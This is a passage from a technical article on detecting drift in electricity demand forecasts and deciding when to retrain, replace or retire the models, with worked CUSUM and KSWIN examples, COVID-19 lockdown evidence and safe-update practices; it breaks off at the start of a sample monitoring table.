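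Suppose 30% of the days in the invented region's training data were cold, 50% mild and 20% hot, and the latest month was 10% cold, 50% mild and 40% hot. The cold band contributes 0.22 to the index, the mild band zero and the hot band 0.14, for a total of 0.36. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large change. But the threshold is the same however much data there is, and with ten bands and only 30 daily readings, chance alone produces an index of about 0.3.

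The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bands. At every temperature, it compares the share of older readings below that level with the share of recent readings below it, and its statistic $D$ is the largest gap. KSWIN applies this test in a moving window. A typical version keeps the last 100 readings, takes the newest 30, draws another 30 at random from the rest and raises an alarm if

$$D > \sqrt{\frac{-\ln(\alpha/2)}{r}}$$

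where $r$ is 30 and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a false alarm in one test. With $\alpha$ at 0.005, the gap has to exceed 0.45. Suppose that in late spring 21 of the 30 older days were below 15 °C at noon, but only 6 of the newest 30 were. The gap is 0.5 and KSWIN raises an alarm, although all that has happened is that summer is coming.

A change in the shape of demand can leave its average unchanged. FEDD, a detector for data recorded over time, therefore summarises a stretch of readings with eight statistics, including the variance and the correlation between successive values. It measures how far these differ from the statistics of a reference stretch and raises an alarm based on a moving average of the distances. Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the Unknown*, applied FEDD to forecasts of computer use at the bank ING. It could not calculate its statistics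 across gaps in the record, so they joined up the remaining readings. Electricity meter records have gaps too, and joining a 09:00 reading to one from 15:00 would itself change the apparent shape of the day's demand.

Input tests can run before ground truth arrives, and even before the control room uses the forecast. They can detect a heatwave beyond the training range, or a weather feed that has switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit. They cannot detect pure concept drift, because $P(X)$ does not change. For example, no test on temperature and calendar data would have detected the effect of the Boston lockdown.

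A model's confidence can give another early sign of drift. *FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) used it to estimate accuracy while the true outcomes were unknown. This method works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and drift can make calibration worse too. An operator that combines several demand models can also monitor how much they disagree, although this won't reveal errors that all the models share.

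### Following the errors

Detectors that follow errors have to wait for ground truth, but they respond to either kind of drift once it affects accuracy.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small errors that would each look harmless. A one-sided version for forecasts that are too low is

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

Here $z_t$ is the day's average shortfall, actual demand minus forecast, divided by the normal standard deviation of daily errors. The allowance $k$ is an amount subtracted each day so that ordinary errors do not build up. An alarm follows when the sum exceeds a threshold $h$. In the invented region the standard deviation is 150 MW, and staff choose an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. After the new data centre opens, the first week looks like this:

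| Day | Shortfall (MW) | Standardised error | Error minus allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 135 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 240 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 165 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 270 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 210 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 195 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 5.8 |

On day 6 the sum only equals the threshold, so the alarm does not trigger until day 7, when the sum reaches 5.8. No daily error reaches two standard deviations, so a rule that flags only large daily errors would not have raised an alarm all week. Staff need a second sum, with the signs reversed, to catch forecasts that are too high.

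A lower threshold gives earlier alarms and more false ones. Standard tables for an allowance of 0.5 give these averages:

| Threshold | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a 75 MW bias | Days to detect a 150 MW bias | Days to detect a 300 MW bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 335 | 27 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 930 | 38 | 10 | 4 |

If staff lowered the threshold from 5 to 4, they would detect the data centre two days sooner on average, but false alarms would be nearly three times as frequent. Keeping more sums also makes false alarms more frequent. If staff keep a separate sum for each hour of the day, each with a threshold of 5, the 24 sums together produce a false alarm about every 39 days.

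The Page–Hinkley test is a close relative. It adds up how far each error $x_i$ lies above the average of all errors so far, $\bar{x}_i$, less a small allowance $\delta$:

$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}(x_i - \bar{x}_i - \delta)$$

The Page-Hinkley test keeps a running sum, $m_t$, of how far each error is above or below the average error so far. It raises an alarm when $m_t$ rises more than a set amount above its lowest value. If the average were fixed, the test would be the same as a CUSUM. With a running average, staff don't have to define a normal error in advance, but the average also rises during a slow drift, which makes the drift harder to detect.

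ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In its original form it tries every way of cutting the window into $n_0$ older and $n_1$ newer errors. If their averages differ by more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}$$

it raises an alarm and discards the older part. Here $\delta$ sets the tolerance for false alarms. ADWIN needs no fixed window length and no assumption about the shape of the errors, but it does need a lot of data. Suppose the region's daily errors lie between −500 and +500 MW, and $\delta$ is 0.002. With 90 days of errors from before the data centre opened and 14 from after, the two averages would have to differ by about 710 MW. Half-hourly errors over the same days bring this down to about 120 MW, but successive half-hours are not independent, so the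 formula no longer guarantees the stated rate of false alarms.

### When errors are linked

The CUSUM table also assumes that errors are independent and average zero when nothing is wrong. Errors in demand forecasts rarely meet either condition. A weather system can cause similar errors for several days in a row, and a model may forecast slightly low every April. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that its demand model's errors were correlated over time, contrary to the model's assumptions.

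Correlated errors and seasonal bias both cause false alarms. If the correlation between one day's error and the next is 0.5, and fades steadily over longer gaps, a long average of daily errors is only as reliable as an average of a third as many independent errors. If the invented region's forecast is 50 MW too low every April, that harmless bias cuts the average time between false alarms from 930 days to about three months while it lasts.

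Operators can correct for the seasonal part by subtracting the usual error for the time of year and type of day before they standardise. To correct for the correlation, they can predict each error from the previous one and apply the CUSUM to the remainder. With a correlation of 0.5, they would use $z_t - 0.5z_{t-1}$, rescaled to a standard deviation of one. This restores the false alarm rate but slows detection, because the correction also removes part of a real bias. The average wait to detect the 150 MW data centre grows from ten days to about four weeks. Operators can also use a simpler method that doesn't need the table. They replay several years of their own errors through the detector and choose the threshold that would have given a tolerable number of false alarms.

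Operators can remove weather errors more directly. CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2020) describes how staff at California's system operator re-ran the demand model afterwards, correcting for the largest known weather errors. They called the remaining difference between modeled and actual demand "model error", and they knew its normal range. In spring 2020 this error went outside that range, which let them estimate the effect of the stay-at-home order at 3.7% of average weekday demand.

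### What happened in the COVID-19 lockdowns

The lockdowns are the best natural experiment on abrupt concept drift, because many operators faced the same kind of shock within weeks of each other and the dates are known. Obst and colleagues work at EDF, France's main electricity supplier, and tested the type of model that EDF relies on for demand forecasts. It adds up separate effects of temperature, time of year, recent demand and so on. They trained it on data from January 2012 to August 2019 and measured the mean absolute percentage error before the lockdown, in its first month and in the following weeks:

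| Method | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| With a correction based on recent errors | 1.34% | 4.28% | 2.65% |
| Effects rescaled after each day's data | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Rescaled daily and given the date of the break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Adjusted using Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
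| Weighted blend of 12 forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The standard model kept predicting too much demand, and in the second period its error was still more than double its earlier level. The blend had almost recovered by then. The researchers used measured temperatures instead of forecasts, so a control room's errors would have been higher.

The table also shows the value of knowing that drift has occurred. The model that rescaled its effects each day was built to change slowly in normal times. Specifying a break on 16 March allowed a large immediate change and cut the model's error in the first month by about a quarter. The government had announced that date, so no statistical detector was needed to find it.

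Italy's lockdown began a week before France's, so the researchers also applied the changes they had measured there to the French forecast. Over the first two days of the French lockdown, the adjusted forecast had a root mean squared error of 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the standard model. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and the adjusted forecast became less accurate than the unadjusted one. A forecast that treated every day as a Saturday had an error of 6.09% on its own in the first month. Adding it to the blend still cut the blend's error from 3.01% to 2.54%, because it was too low when most of the other forecasts were too high.

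Chen and colleagues report that the average over-forecast in California rose from 1.28% in April 2019 to 5.39% in April 2020. They say they compared randomly selected days, and CAISO's own chart of monthly day-ahead errors goes up to only 3%, so 5.39% may overstate the error for the whole month. In Germany, by their figures, a 3.51% under-forecast became a 2.49% over-forecast, so a monitor that tracked only the size of the average bias would have recorded an improvement.

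The benefit of adjusting the model depended heavily on the forecast horizon. In April, CAISO's adjusted model reduced the day-ahead error by 2.17 percentage points compared with the unadjusted one. The reduction was 0.26 points an hour ahead and 0.03 points in the final five-minute market. Short-range forecasts start from the latest metered demand, which already includes the effect of a lockdown, so they need less correction but are also poorly suited to detecting drift.

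Errors also clustered at certain hours. In *Impacts of statewide lockdowns on the United States power grid* (2020), the company Invenia found that MISO, PJM and New York's system operator, NYISO, all over-forecast the rise in demand towards the morning peak, with the worst errors at about 6:00. NYISO built a separate COVID model and compared its errors with the production model's (Alonge and Edelson, *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions*, 2020).

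National Grid ESO met its demand forecasting target in May 2020, during Britain's first lockdown (National Grid ESO, 2020). National Grid ESO's *ESO Forward Plan 2020-21 Monthly Reporting* (2020) gives a mean absolute error of 550 MW in July, against a benchmark of 473 MW, and attributes the miss to the easing of restrictions and to new local lockdowns. On the worst days, solar forecasts were the most common source of error. Current News' *National Grid ESO fails to hit benchmarks* (2020) reports another miss in August, with an error of 510 MW against a benchmark of 447 MW. National Grid ESO's *ESO October 2020 Monthly Reporting* (2020) gives an error of 547.5 MW, which was nearly the same as in July but met the target, mainly because the benchmark had risen to 562 MW.

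Adapting forecasts to a temporary change can make them wrong once the change ends. During lockdown, National Grid ESO mostly forecast demand more than a week ahead by extending the most recent week's pattern, as one of its forecasters explained in npower Business Solutions' *Managing energy demand over lockdown*. This is reasonable only while restrictions last. In *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024), a model for France and Germany treated the low demand of spring 2020 as permanent and predicted too little demand for much of the following year. Adding the lockdown dates fixed this in hindsight, but in spring 2020 nobody knew when the lockdowns would end.

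As a remedy, Chen and colleagues added phone-based measures of driving and public transport use, which in Boston had fallen in step with electricity demand. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) found that similar data cut a neural network's percentage error by 3.38 points during lockdown. Such data turn concept drift back into data drift. Tuesdays with the same temperature no longer have the same demand, but they roughly do if traffic is also the same.

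### Data centres and rooftop solar

The drift that operators now face starts without any announcement. In Virginia, Dominion Energy serves about 5 GW of data centres, which make up 15–20% of its demand. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) notes that outside summer this load depends relatively little on temperature. As data centres' share of demand grows, a cold day raises total demand by a smaller percentage than it used to, so the relationship a demand model learned from older records becomes less accurate.

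*ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that weekly average peak demand in Texas exceeded the 2023 record in each of six weeks from late July. A model that uses recent demand as an input may then receive values higher than any in its training data.

Large customers can also change their demand within minutes. On 22 July 2026, a transmission line fault led many data centres in Northern Virginia to switch to backup power, and roughly 3,000 MW of demand left the grid at once, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* (2026). If the load returns, this is an isolated event rather than drift. Staff who monitor forecasts should exclude such hours from drift alarms but count them separately in case they become common.

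Past demand gives little warning of a new data centre. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) lists what forecasters need to know: which projects are real, when they will connect, how quickly they will reach full power and whether they will use less when prices are high. PJM adds data centres to its long-term forecast by hand because its statistical model cannot capture them. In January 2026, PJM lowered its forecast of that summer's peak by 2,564 MW, or 1.6%, including 0.7 percentage points from revised assumptions about large customers (POWER, *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory*, 2026). The long-term forecast is separate from the daily ones used to run the grid, but a list of connection dates would help with both. In the invented region, such a list would have explained the 150 MW bias on the first day.

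Published figures for how much data centres add to an operator's day-ahead forecast error are hard to find. The research concentrates on individual sites, and *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that many studies use private or synthetic data, which makes their results difficult to compare. Once a site is running, its short-term demand may be quite predictable. *Regime-Adaptive Weighted Ensemble Learning for Computing-Driven Dynamic Load Forecasting* (2026) reports errors below 1% when forecasting minutes ahead. Such short-range forecasts do not help a planner who needs to know demand for the next day or month.

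Drift from solar growth has been recorded for longer. National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, noted in its review of 2019–20 that the changing mix of generation was making demand harder to forecast. It recorded a new low in demand on Britain's transmission network, 13.4 GW, on 28 June 2020, during the pandemic. Demand fell to 12.9 GW in July 2026 without a lockdown, but the heat and computer problems that summer make it hard to tell how much of the forecast error came from solar growth.

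### Do the alarms come at the right time?

Critics object that drift detectors raise alarms over harmless changes and miss slow, harmful ones. The evidence for the first objection is strong. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) found that 190 of the 428 inputs in a set of payment records had shifted significantly, yet the fraud model showed no consistent loss of accuracy. Testing many inputs also makes false alarms more likely. If a demand model has 50 independent inputs and staff test each one daily with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm on any given day is about 40%.

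Input tests can also miss harmful changes. Zafar and colleagues added noise to the ages in a set of criminal records. The noise raised the model's false positive rate, but a test that examined one input at a time did not detect the change.

Detectors that track errors also raise false alarms. Dasari tested a rule that triggered retraining whenever the recent error rate exceeded a fixed level. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, the rule used 66–77% of its permitted retrainings before the drift began. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) found that for gradual drift, ADWIN's average precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was between 0.03 and 0.10. On average, at least nine in ten of its alarms were therefore false.

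ADWIN also missed gradual drift in Dasari's experiments. When the model updated after every observation, ADWIN raised no alarm in any of 27 runs, but this did little harm because the model had already adapted. The misses did more harm when the model was frozen between retrainings. ADWIN triggered only 30% of the permitted retrainings, and accuracy after the drift was 55%, barely better than the 50% without retraining.

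None of these results comes from grid demand forecasts. Dasari used a simple model that sorts cases into two classes, so each error is either 0 or 1, whereas a demand error also has a size and a direction. Still, some detectors are weak at finding slow change because of how they work. Suppose electric cars add 1 MW a day to a bias in the invented region. A detector that compares the last 30 days with the 30 before finds a difference of only 30 MW, which is less than the normal random variation of about 39 MW. It will find the same 30 MW difference each month while the bias keeps growing.

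A CUSUM with a fixed reference avoids this problem. Ignoring random errors, the sum stays at zero until the bias exceeds the 75 MW allowance, then grows and triggers an alarm on day 114. Random errors would usually trigger the alarm earlier. The reference must be the errors from the original tests, because resetting it every month would hide the drift again.

Combining detectors can also help. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for supply chain forecasts, raises an alarm only when at least three of its four detectors agree. It caught 98% of drifts with a median delay of five days and a false positive rate of 3%. If that rate applied to a daily check, each forecast would still produce about 11 false alarms a year.

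For grid-wide demand, the objection is a good reason not to act on an input alarm alone. Ground truth arrives within hours, so the errors can show whether a shift does harm, and the input tests can help explain where the shift came from. The objection matters more where ground truth is slow or missing, because an input alarm may then be the only warning.

When a detector raises no alarms, staff may also wrongly conclude that the model is stable. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), which forecasts the workload of cloud computers, used a detector whose first alarm rule never triggered. The rule required the error to rise by about 0.03 above normal, but the typical rise was about 0.005. Staff can test a detector by adding a known drift to last year's errors, such as a sudden shift of 150 MW or one that grows by 1 MW a day, and recording how long the alarm takes to trigger.

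## When should a model be retrained, replaced or retired?

A drift alarm shows that something has changed, but staff still have to decide how to respond. If a weather feed has failed, they should repair the feed, because retraining would fit the model to bad data. If a new data centre explains the error, they can add its 150 MW load to the forecast by hand the same day. Retraining, which means fitting the model again to newer records, suits changes that staff can't correct so simply. Operators can retrain on a schedule, retrain after an alarm, or let the model update itself continuously. They also have to decide how far back the training data should go.

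### Schedule, alarm or continuous updating

Retraining on a fixed schedule, such as the first of each month, is the easiest approach to plan. Staff know when they will have a new version to check, and each version adjusts to slow drift that a detector might miss. But the schedule doesn't depend on events on the grid. If conditions change on the 2nd, the model isn't retrained for four weeks, and retraining during a lockdown fits the model to behaviour that may soon end.

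Retraining after an alarm avoids the wait, but there is little data yet about the new conditions. In the invented region, the alarm came seven days after the data centre opened. If staff retrain on three years of records, those seven days make up 0.6% of the data. A model with no input marking the change would raise its forecast by about 1 MW instead of 150 MW. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) proposes a test of whether enough data has arrived since the drift, and compares it with retraining on the last 128, 512 or 2,048 readings. For half-hourly demand, those windows would cover about three days, eleven days and six weeks.

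Continuous updating adjusts the model a little after every reading. It follows slow drift well, but nobody checks the data before the model learns from it. Suppose a model shifts its forecast by 5% of each half-hourly error, and a faulty meter makes demand look 1,000 MW too low for six hours. After 12 readings the forecast has fallen by

$$1{,}000 \times (1 - 0.95^{12}) \approx 460 \text{ MW}$$

which is more than the region's 400 MW of reserve for forecast error. Six hours after engineers repair the meter, the forecast is still about 250 MW too low. A monthly retraining could take in the same readings, but staff would have had time to find them, and six hours is a tiny part of a training set. Operators who update continuously therefore need checks that pause learning when readings look implausible, and a limit on how far the model can move in a day. The limit also slows the response to a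 real change.

Extreme weather is particularly difficult for this method. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) notes that during extreme events there are few useful samples, measured outcomes may arrive late, and rapid updates can be unstable.

### Recent data or the full history

Training a model on a recent window, such as the last 12 months, excludes outdated relationships but also rare events. If the region's last severe cold spell was three winters ago, the training data contains no example of one. The full history includes the cold spell, but also years when the region had few electric cars and no large data centre.

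One compromise is to give older records less weight. Obst and colleagues did this in one of their models of French demand, where a record from day $s$ has the weight

$$w_s = e^{-\mu(t-s)}$$

on day $t$, and $\mu$ sets how quickly old data fades. If the weight halves every six months, a cold spell from two years ago keeps a sixteenth of its original influence. They chose $\mu$ using the year before September 2019. A rate that suits an ordinary year may be too slow for a lockdown, while a rate that suits a lockdown would make the forecast unsteady in an ordinary year.

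Training on less data also saves energy. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict disk and job failures in data centres. Using only recent data cut energy consumption by up to 25%, and retraining only when a detector found drift cut it by up to 40%, depending on the detector. These savings matter much less for a single grid-wide forecast than for a company with thousands of models. Hertel and colleagues needed under 12 minutes on one graphics processor to train their best model for the TransnetBW area. A system operator can therefore choose the training window by how well the model performs on difficult days.

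Whichever window they use, staff have to decide what to do with unusual data. They should remove corrupted readings, such as zeros from a dead meter. Accurate readings from exceptional periods, such as a lockdown, are worth keeping with a label, so that staff can leave them out of ordinary retraining and use them if similar conditions return. Corrupted and accurate readings can be hard to tell apart at first. An automatic filter that deletes implausible temperatures may delete readings from a record heatwave, when the model has too few examples of such conditions.

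### Three experiments on retraining

Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting*, tested alarm-triggered retraining on a growing heat network in Munich that supplied 11 buildings by the end of the study. They trained eight models on data from 2020 and ran each one through the next four years twice. In one run the model never changed. In the other, they retrained it from scratch on the preceding year of data after each KSWIN alarm. The errors below are root mean squared errors as a share of average heat demand, averaged over the eight models:

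| Year | Drift alarms | Error without retraining | Error with retraining | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 65 | 19.96% | 19.09% | 4.4% |
| 2022 | 26 | 19.55% | 17.62% | 9.9% |
| 2023 | 27 | 22.85% | 19.67% | 13.9% |
| 2024 | 31 | 20.69% | 16.89% | 18.4% |

Retraining helped more as the original training data got older, but the benefit varied widely between models. Over four years, the error of one decision-tree model fell from 30.0% to 19.3%, while two of the eight models got worse. Gains were not larger in years with more alarms. The experiment did not compare retraining after alarms with retraining on a fixed schedule. The 149 alarms came about ten days apart on average, so retraining every two weeks might have worked just as well.

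In a case study at ING, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues compared retraining after alarms with retraining on a schedule. They used nine months of data on processor and memory use from eight machines, which gave 16 series, and forecast two weeks ahead. Responding to FEDD alarms required 50–67% fewer retrainings than the bank's monthly schedule. Accuracy improved for seven series, worsened for eight and stayed the same for one. Most differences were small, but they ranged from 6.7% better to 19.2% worse. The worst result came from a machine with short, sudden changes. FEDD stops checking after an alarm until it has enough new reference data, and the researchers think it missed changes during this pause. Only about six months of data were left for testing, so halving the number of retrainings saved roughly three per series.

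The largest of the three experiments is Dasari's comparison of retraining policies, with 3,933 runs on artificial data, network-intrusion records and loan defaults. Each policy could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, its accuracy after drift on the artificial data was:

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
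| When the error rate exceeds a set level | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| After an ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on both real datasets. It did worse than the alarms under recurring drift, though this difference could be due to chance. When the model updated after every observation, no policy differed meaningfully from never retraining. That result depends on using a simple linear model and receiving the true outcome immediately after each prediction.

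Dasari also found that when training and deployment took 520 steps and a new model was scheduled every 500, every second retraining was skipped because the previous one was still in progress. An operator that schedules retraining monthly but takes five weeks to check each new version would similarly retrain only every two months.

None of these three experiments tests grid operation, and their results depend on what was scarce. False alarms were a problem in Dasari's experiment because each used up part of a limited allowance, while ING wanted to save computing time across many models. A system operator with one important demand forecast is more likely to be short of people to check new versions. A regular schedule, with an extra retraining when staff have confirmed the cause of an alarm, seems a sensible default. Dasari lists this combination as future work but did not test it.

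### Evidence from electricity

Electricity studies give mixed results on frequent retraining. Hertel and colleagues found that monthly training worked better than yearly training for models trained on all earlier data, but they did not test alarms. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) found little benefit from weekly or monthly retraining of models that predict prices in Germany's reserve market. Revenue barely changed, and some models did worse. However, the test period was only a seventh of the data, so retraining could add little new information.

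A small correction can sometimes replace much of the retraining. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) describes forecasts of electricity demand after the first lockdowns. Adding a short-term correction based on recent observations cut one neural network's mean absolute error by 57% in 2021, a much larger reduction than in the stable period before the pandemic.

*Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (He, Uhrweiller and Sick, 2026) is the most detailed electricity study of incremental updating. It used 23 months of data from 95 generators, consumers and groups of consumers in a regional grid. Each model trained on the first 104 days, then updated itself over about 570 days whenever it had collected several thousand readings that it had predicted badly. The final month of data was the test set.

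The main worry with such updates is forgetting, where learning from new data damages what the model learned before. One remedy is a penalty on changes to important parameters. The model minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on new data, $\theta_i$ is a parameter, $\theta_i^*$ is its value before the update, $F_i$ estimates how much the older data depended on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another remedy is replay, which mixes old data, or artificial data resembling it, into each update. The table gives average errors as a share of each site's capacity:

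| Method | Error in the final month | Increase in error on the first 104 days |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 16.5% | – |
| Trained once on all data before the test | 14.2% | – |
| Penalty | 14.0% | 206% |
| Penalty, plus recent data that the model already predicted well | 13.5% | 208% |
| Replay of randomly chosen old data | 15.9% | 108% |
| Replay of artificial data | 15.2% | 34% |

The methods with a penalty forgot more than these replay methods but forecast the final month better. He and colleagues suggest that forgetting helped because the relation between weather and power had changed. But one month is a short test, and it cannot show what would happen if conditions from the first 104 days returned.

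*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) found almost no forgetting when electricity models were updated in sequence, with or without replay. In many cases, errors on earlier data fell slightly. Forgetting may therefore be a small problem for average accuracy, since daily and weekly patterns persist. But a model could get worse at predicting rare events with little change in its average accuracy, because those events contribute so few readings to the average.

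Replay does not necessarily preserve a model's performance on rare events either. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026), a model that calculates power flows, mixes randomly chosen old scenarios into each update. If the invented region drew 3,000 hours at random from three years of records, it would get only five or six hours of a 48-hour cold spell. Its staff would do better to pick the extreme days themselves and include them in every update.

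### Do pretrained models solve the problem?

Pretrained time-series models such as Chronos-2 need no local training. The operator supplies recent local readings, called the context, with each forecast request. New readings change the forecast without changing the model.

This worked well in Munich, where Spoek and colleagues report 2024 errors of 12.5% for Chronos-2 and 13.1% for TabPFN-TS, which its developers trained only on artificial tables. The best locally trained model, using data from 2023, had an error of 14.6%. Between 2021 and 2024, Chronos-2's lead over the average unchanged local model grew from 5.4 to 8.2 percentage points. Its lead over the models retrained after alarms stayed between 3.7 and 4.5 points, which suggests that new context helped it keep up with change about as well as retraining helped the others.

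Local training still produced more accurate forecasts for a whole grid area. For TransnetBW, Chronos-2 had a mean absolute error of 186.5 MW, 30% higher than the 143.6 MW of the Transformer that Hertel and colleagues retrained every month, largely because Chronos-2 had trouble with holidays.

Pretrained models also leave some of the old problems in place. Staff must still choose how much past data to give the model as context. Twelve weeks worked best for daily forecasts of hourly heat demand in Munich, and a full year was no better, but a 12-week context in early December contains no January cold. A faulty reading can affect the next forecast without passing through a retraining step where staff might catch it. Staff also need to check the forecast range. In both heat networks that Spoek and colleagues studied, actual demand exceeded the top of Chronos-2's range too often, which is dangerous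 for anyone who uses that range to set reserve.

Pretrained models reduce the need for retraining, but operators still have to test and monitor them. The supplier decides what goes into the training data and when to release a new version, so an operator that finds errors in its holiday forecasts may have to wait for the supplier to fix them. Operators can download an open model such as Chronos-2 and keep using the same copy, but if the supplier runs the model on its own computers, a new version could suddenly change the forecasts. If neighbouring operators use the same model, they could all forecast too little demand on the same evening. Pretrained models may be most useful for new sites with little data, or for checking the forecasts of a locally trained model.

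### How to update a model safely

A new version can be worse than the one it replaces, as happened with two of the eight models in Munich. Staff should therefore be able to reject it before it affects operation, or undo the change afterwards. They first store the current version with its code, settings, training data and required software, so that they can run it again exactly as it was. The new version gets its own version number and doesn't change during the tests.

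The next test uses past extreme days. Suppose the invented region trains a candidate model on the last 12 months of data. Its average error is 118 MW, compared with 135 MW for the current model. But on the ten coldest evenings on record, its largest shortfall is 520 MW, compared with 380 MW for the current model. The region has 400 MW of reserve for forecast error, so staff should reject the candidate despite its better average.

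This test is fair only if neither model has trained on the ten test evenings. Withholding all ten permanently would waste scarce data, so staff can train ten copies of each model, leaving out a different evening each time. At 12 minutes per copy, this takes two hours per model. Staff also need to add the data centre's 150 MW to the demand recorded before it opened. Otherwise, forecasts from a candidate that has correctly learned today's demand would look 150 MW too high. *Foundation vs. Specialized Models* (2025) uses a broader check, testing each updated model on all the earlier energy datasets as well as the newest one.

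Shadow running then shows how the candidate copes with live data, including late readings and missing weather forecasts. It is a slow way to measure a small gain in accuracy. Suppose the candidate's average error is 15 MW lower than the current model's, and the daily difference in error has a standard deviation of 60 MW. After 30 days the average difference has a standard error of about 11 MW, so the gain could be due to chance. After 90 days the standard error is about 6 MW and the gain is probably real, but by then the candidate's training data is three months older. Operators can measure average accuracy on past data and use a few weeks of shadow running mainly to find practical faults. Shadow running cannot show how batteries or customers would respond to the new forecast, because they do not receive it.

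Releasing a model in stages can reveal those responses while limiting the damage. The region could give the new forecast a 20% weight in its blend for two weeks before raising the weight. It could start the new controller on 60 MW of its 600 MW of batteries. Staff should begin on a working day with no storm in the forecast. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues explain that ING similarly did not retrain immediately after an alarm, because a data scientist had to check the model before it went back into use and might not be available outside working hours.

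If the new version fails, staff can roll back to the previous one, as long as its software and data feeds still work. Rollback will not help if both versions depend on the same broken feed, so the operator also needs a fallback that can run without that feed.

### Monitoring for as long as the model is in use

A demand model may stay in service for ten years, while nearly everything around it changes. To explain an old error, staff need to know which version made the forecast, what data it received, what a forecaster changed and what the meters recorded at the time. A model that updates every half-hour has 17,520 versions a year. If staff store a daily copy of the model and all the readings in between, they can reconstruct the other versions. The law may set how long they must keep these records.

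Repeated updates can hide a slow decline. If each new version's error is 3 MW larger than the last, every comparison with the previous version looks acceptable, but after ten updates the error has grown by 30 MW. Staff should also compare each version with the original test results and with a fixed baseline.

**Supplier changes** can alter a forecast even when the operator has changed nothing. A weather service may release a new version of its model, or a software supplier may stop supporting an old one. Contracts should require notice of changes, time to test them and access to the previous version in the meantime. Staff also need to check that an update really comes from the supplier, because an attacker could use a fake one to get into the operator's systems. To leave a supplier, the operator needs its own copies of past forecasts and input data, in a format that another system can read.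 Such a move can disrupt forecasting, as it did when NESO moved off its former owner's systems.

Grid operators also need to record changes in sensors and staff. If a weather station moves uphill and reads 1 °C colder, a winter demand forecast may rise even though the weather hasn't changed. Running the old and new sensors side by side for a few weeks lets staff measure the difference. When people leave, their colleagues may not know why a manual correction was made, so each correction needs a written explanation and an end date. Walter and colleagues report that PJM's volunteer machine-learning team had trouble finding replacements with similar skills when members left.

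The monitoring can fail without anyone noticing. Staff should repeat the test with artificial drift after every model update, because the new version has a different normal level of error. They should also check that the alarm reaches someone who responds.

**The fallback also needs monitoring.** In the invented region, the fallback forecasts demand by repeating demand from the last similar day. Its forecasts are off by 300 MW on average, and in the worst hour in a hundred they are 650 MW too low. Before relying on it, the operator would have to raise the reserve for forecast error from 400 MW to 650 MW. The fallback can drift, and staff can forget how to switch to it, so it should run in shadow every day and take over in planned drills.

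**Retirement** is easier to decide if staff set the criteria in advance. A model should be retired if it no longer beats the baseline after retraining, nobody is responsible for it, or nobody acts on its output. Good accuracy alone does not justify using a model, as PJM found when it tested machine learning to identify outage tickets that involved switching on new equipment. One method balanced false alarms and misses well, but each company's tickets needed different preparation, and PJM decided to keep relying on human judgement. Before staff switch off an old model, they need to find every program and spreadsheet that still uses its output.

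### A sample monitoring plan

This plan is for the invented region's demand forecast. It assumes an average error of 120 MW for the model and 300 MW for the baseline, so normal skill is 0.6. The baseline is also the fallback. All thresholds are illustrative, and a real operator would set them from its own error records, reserve and staffing.

| Signal | Frequency | Illustrative threshold | Owner | Action |
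|---|---|---|---|---|
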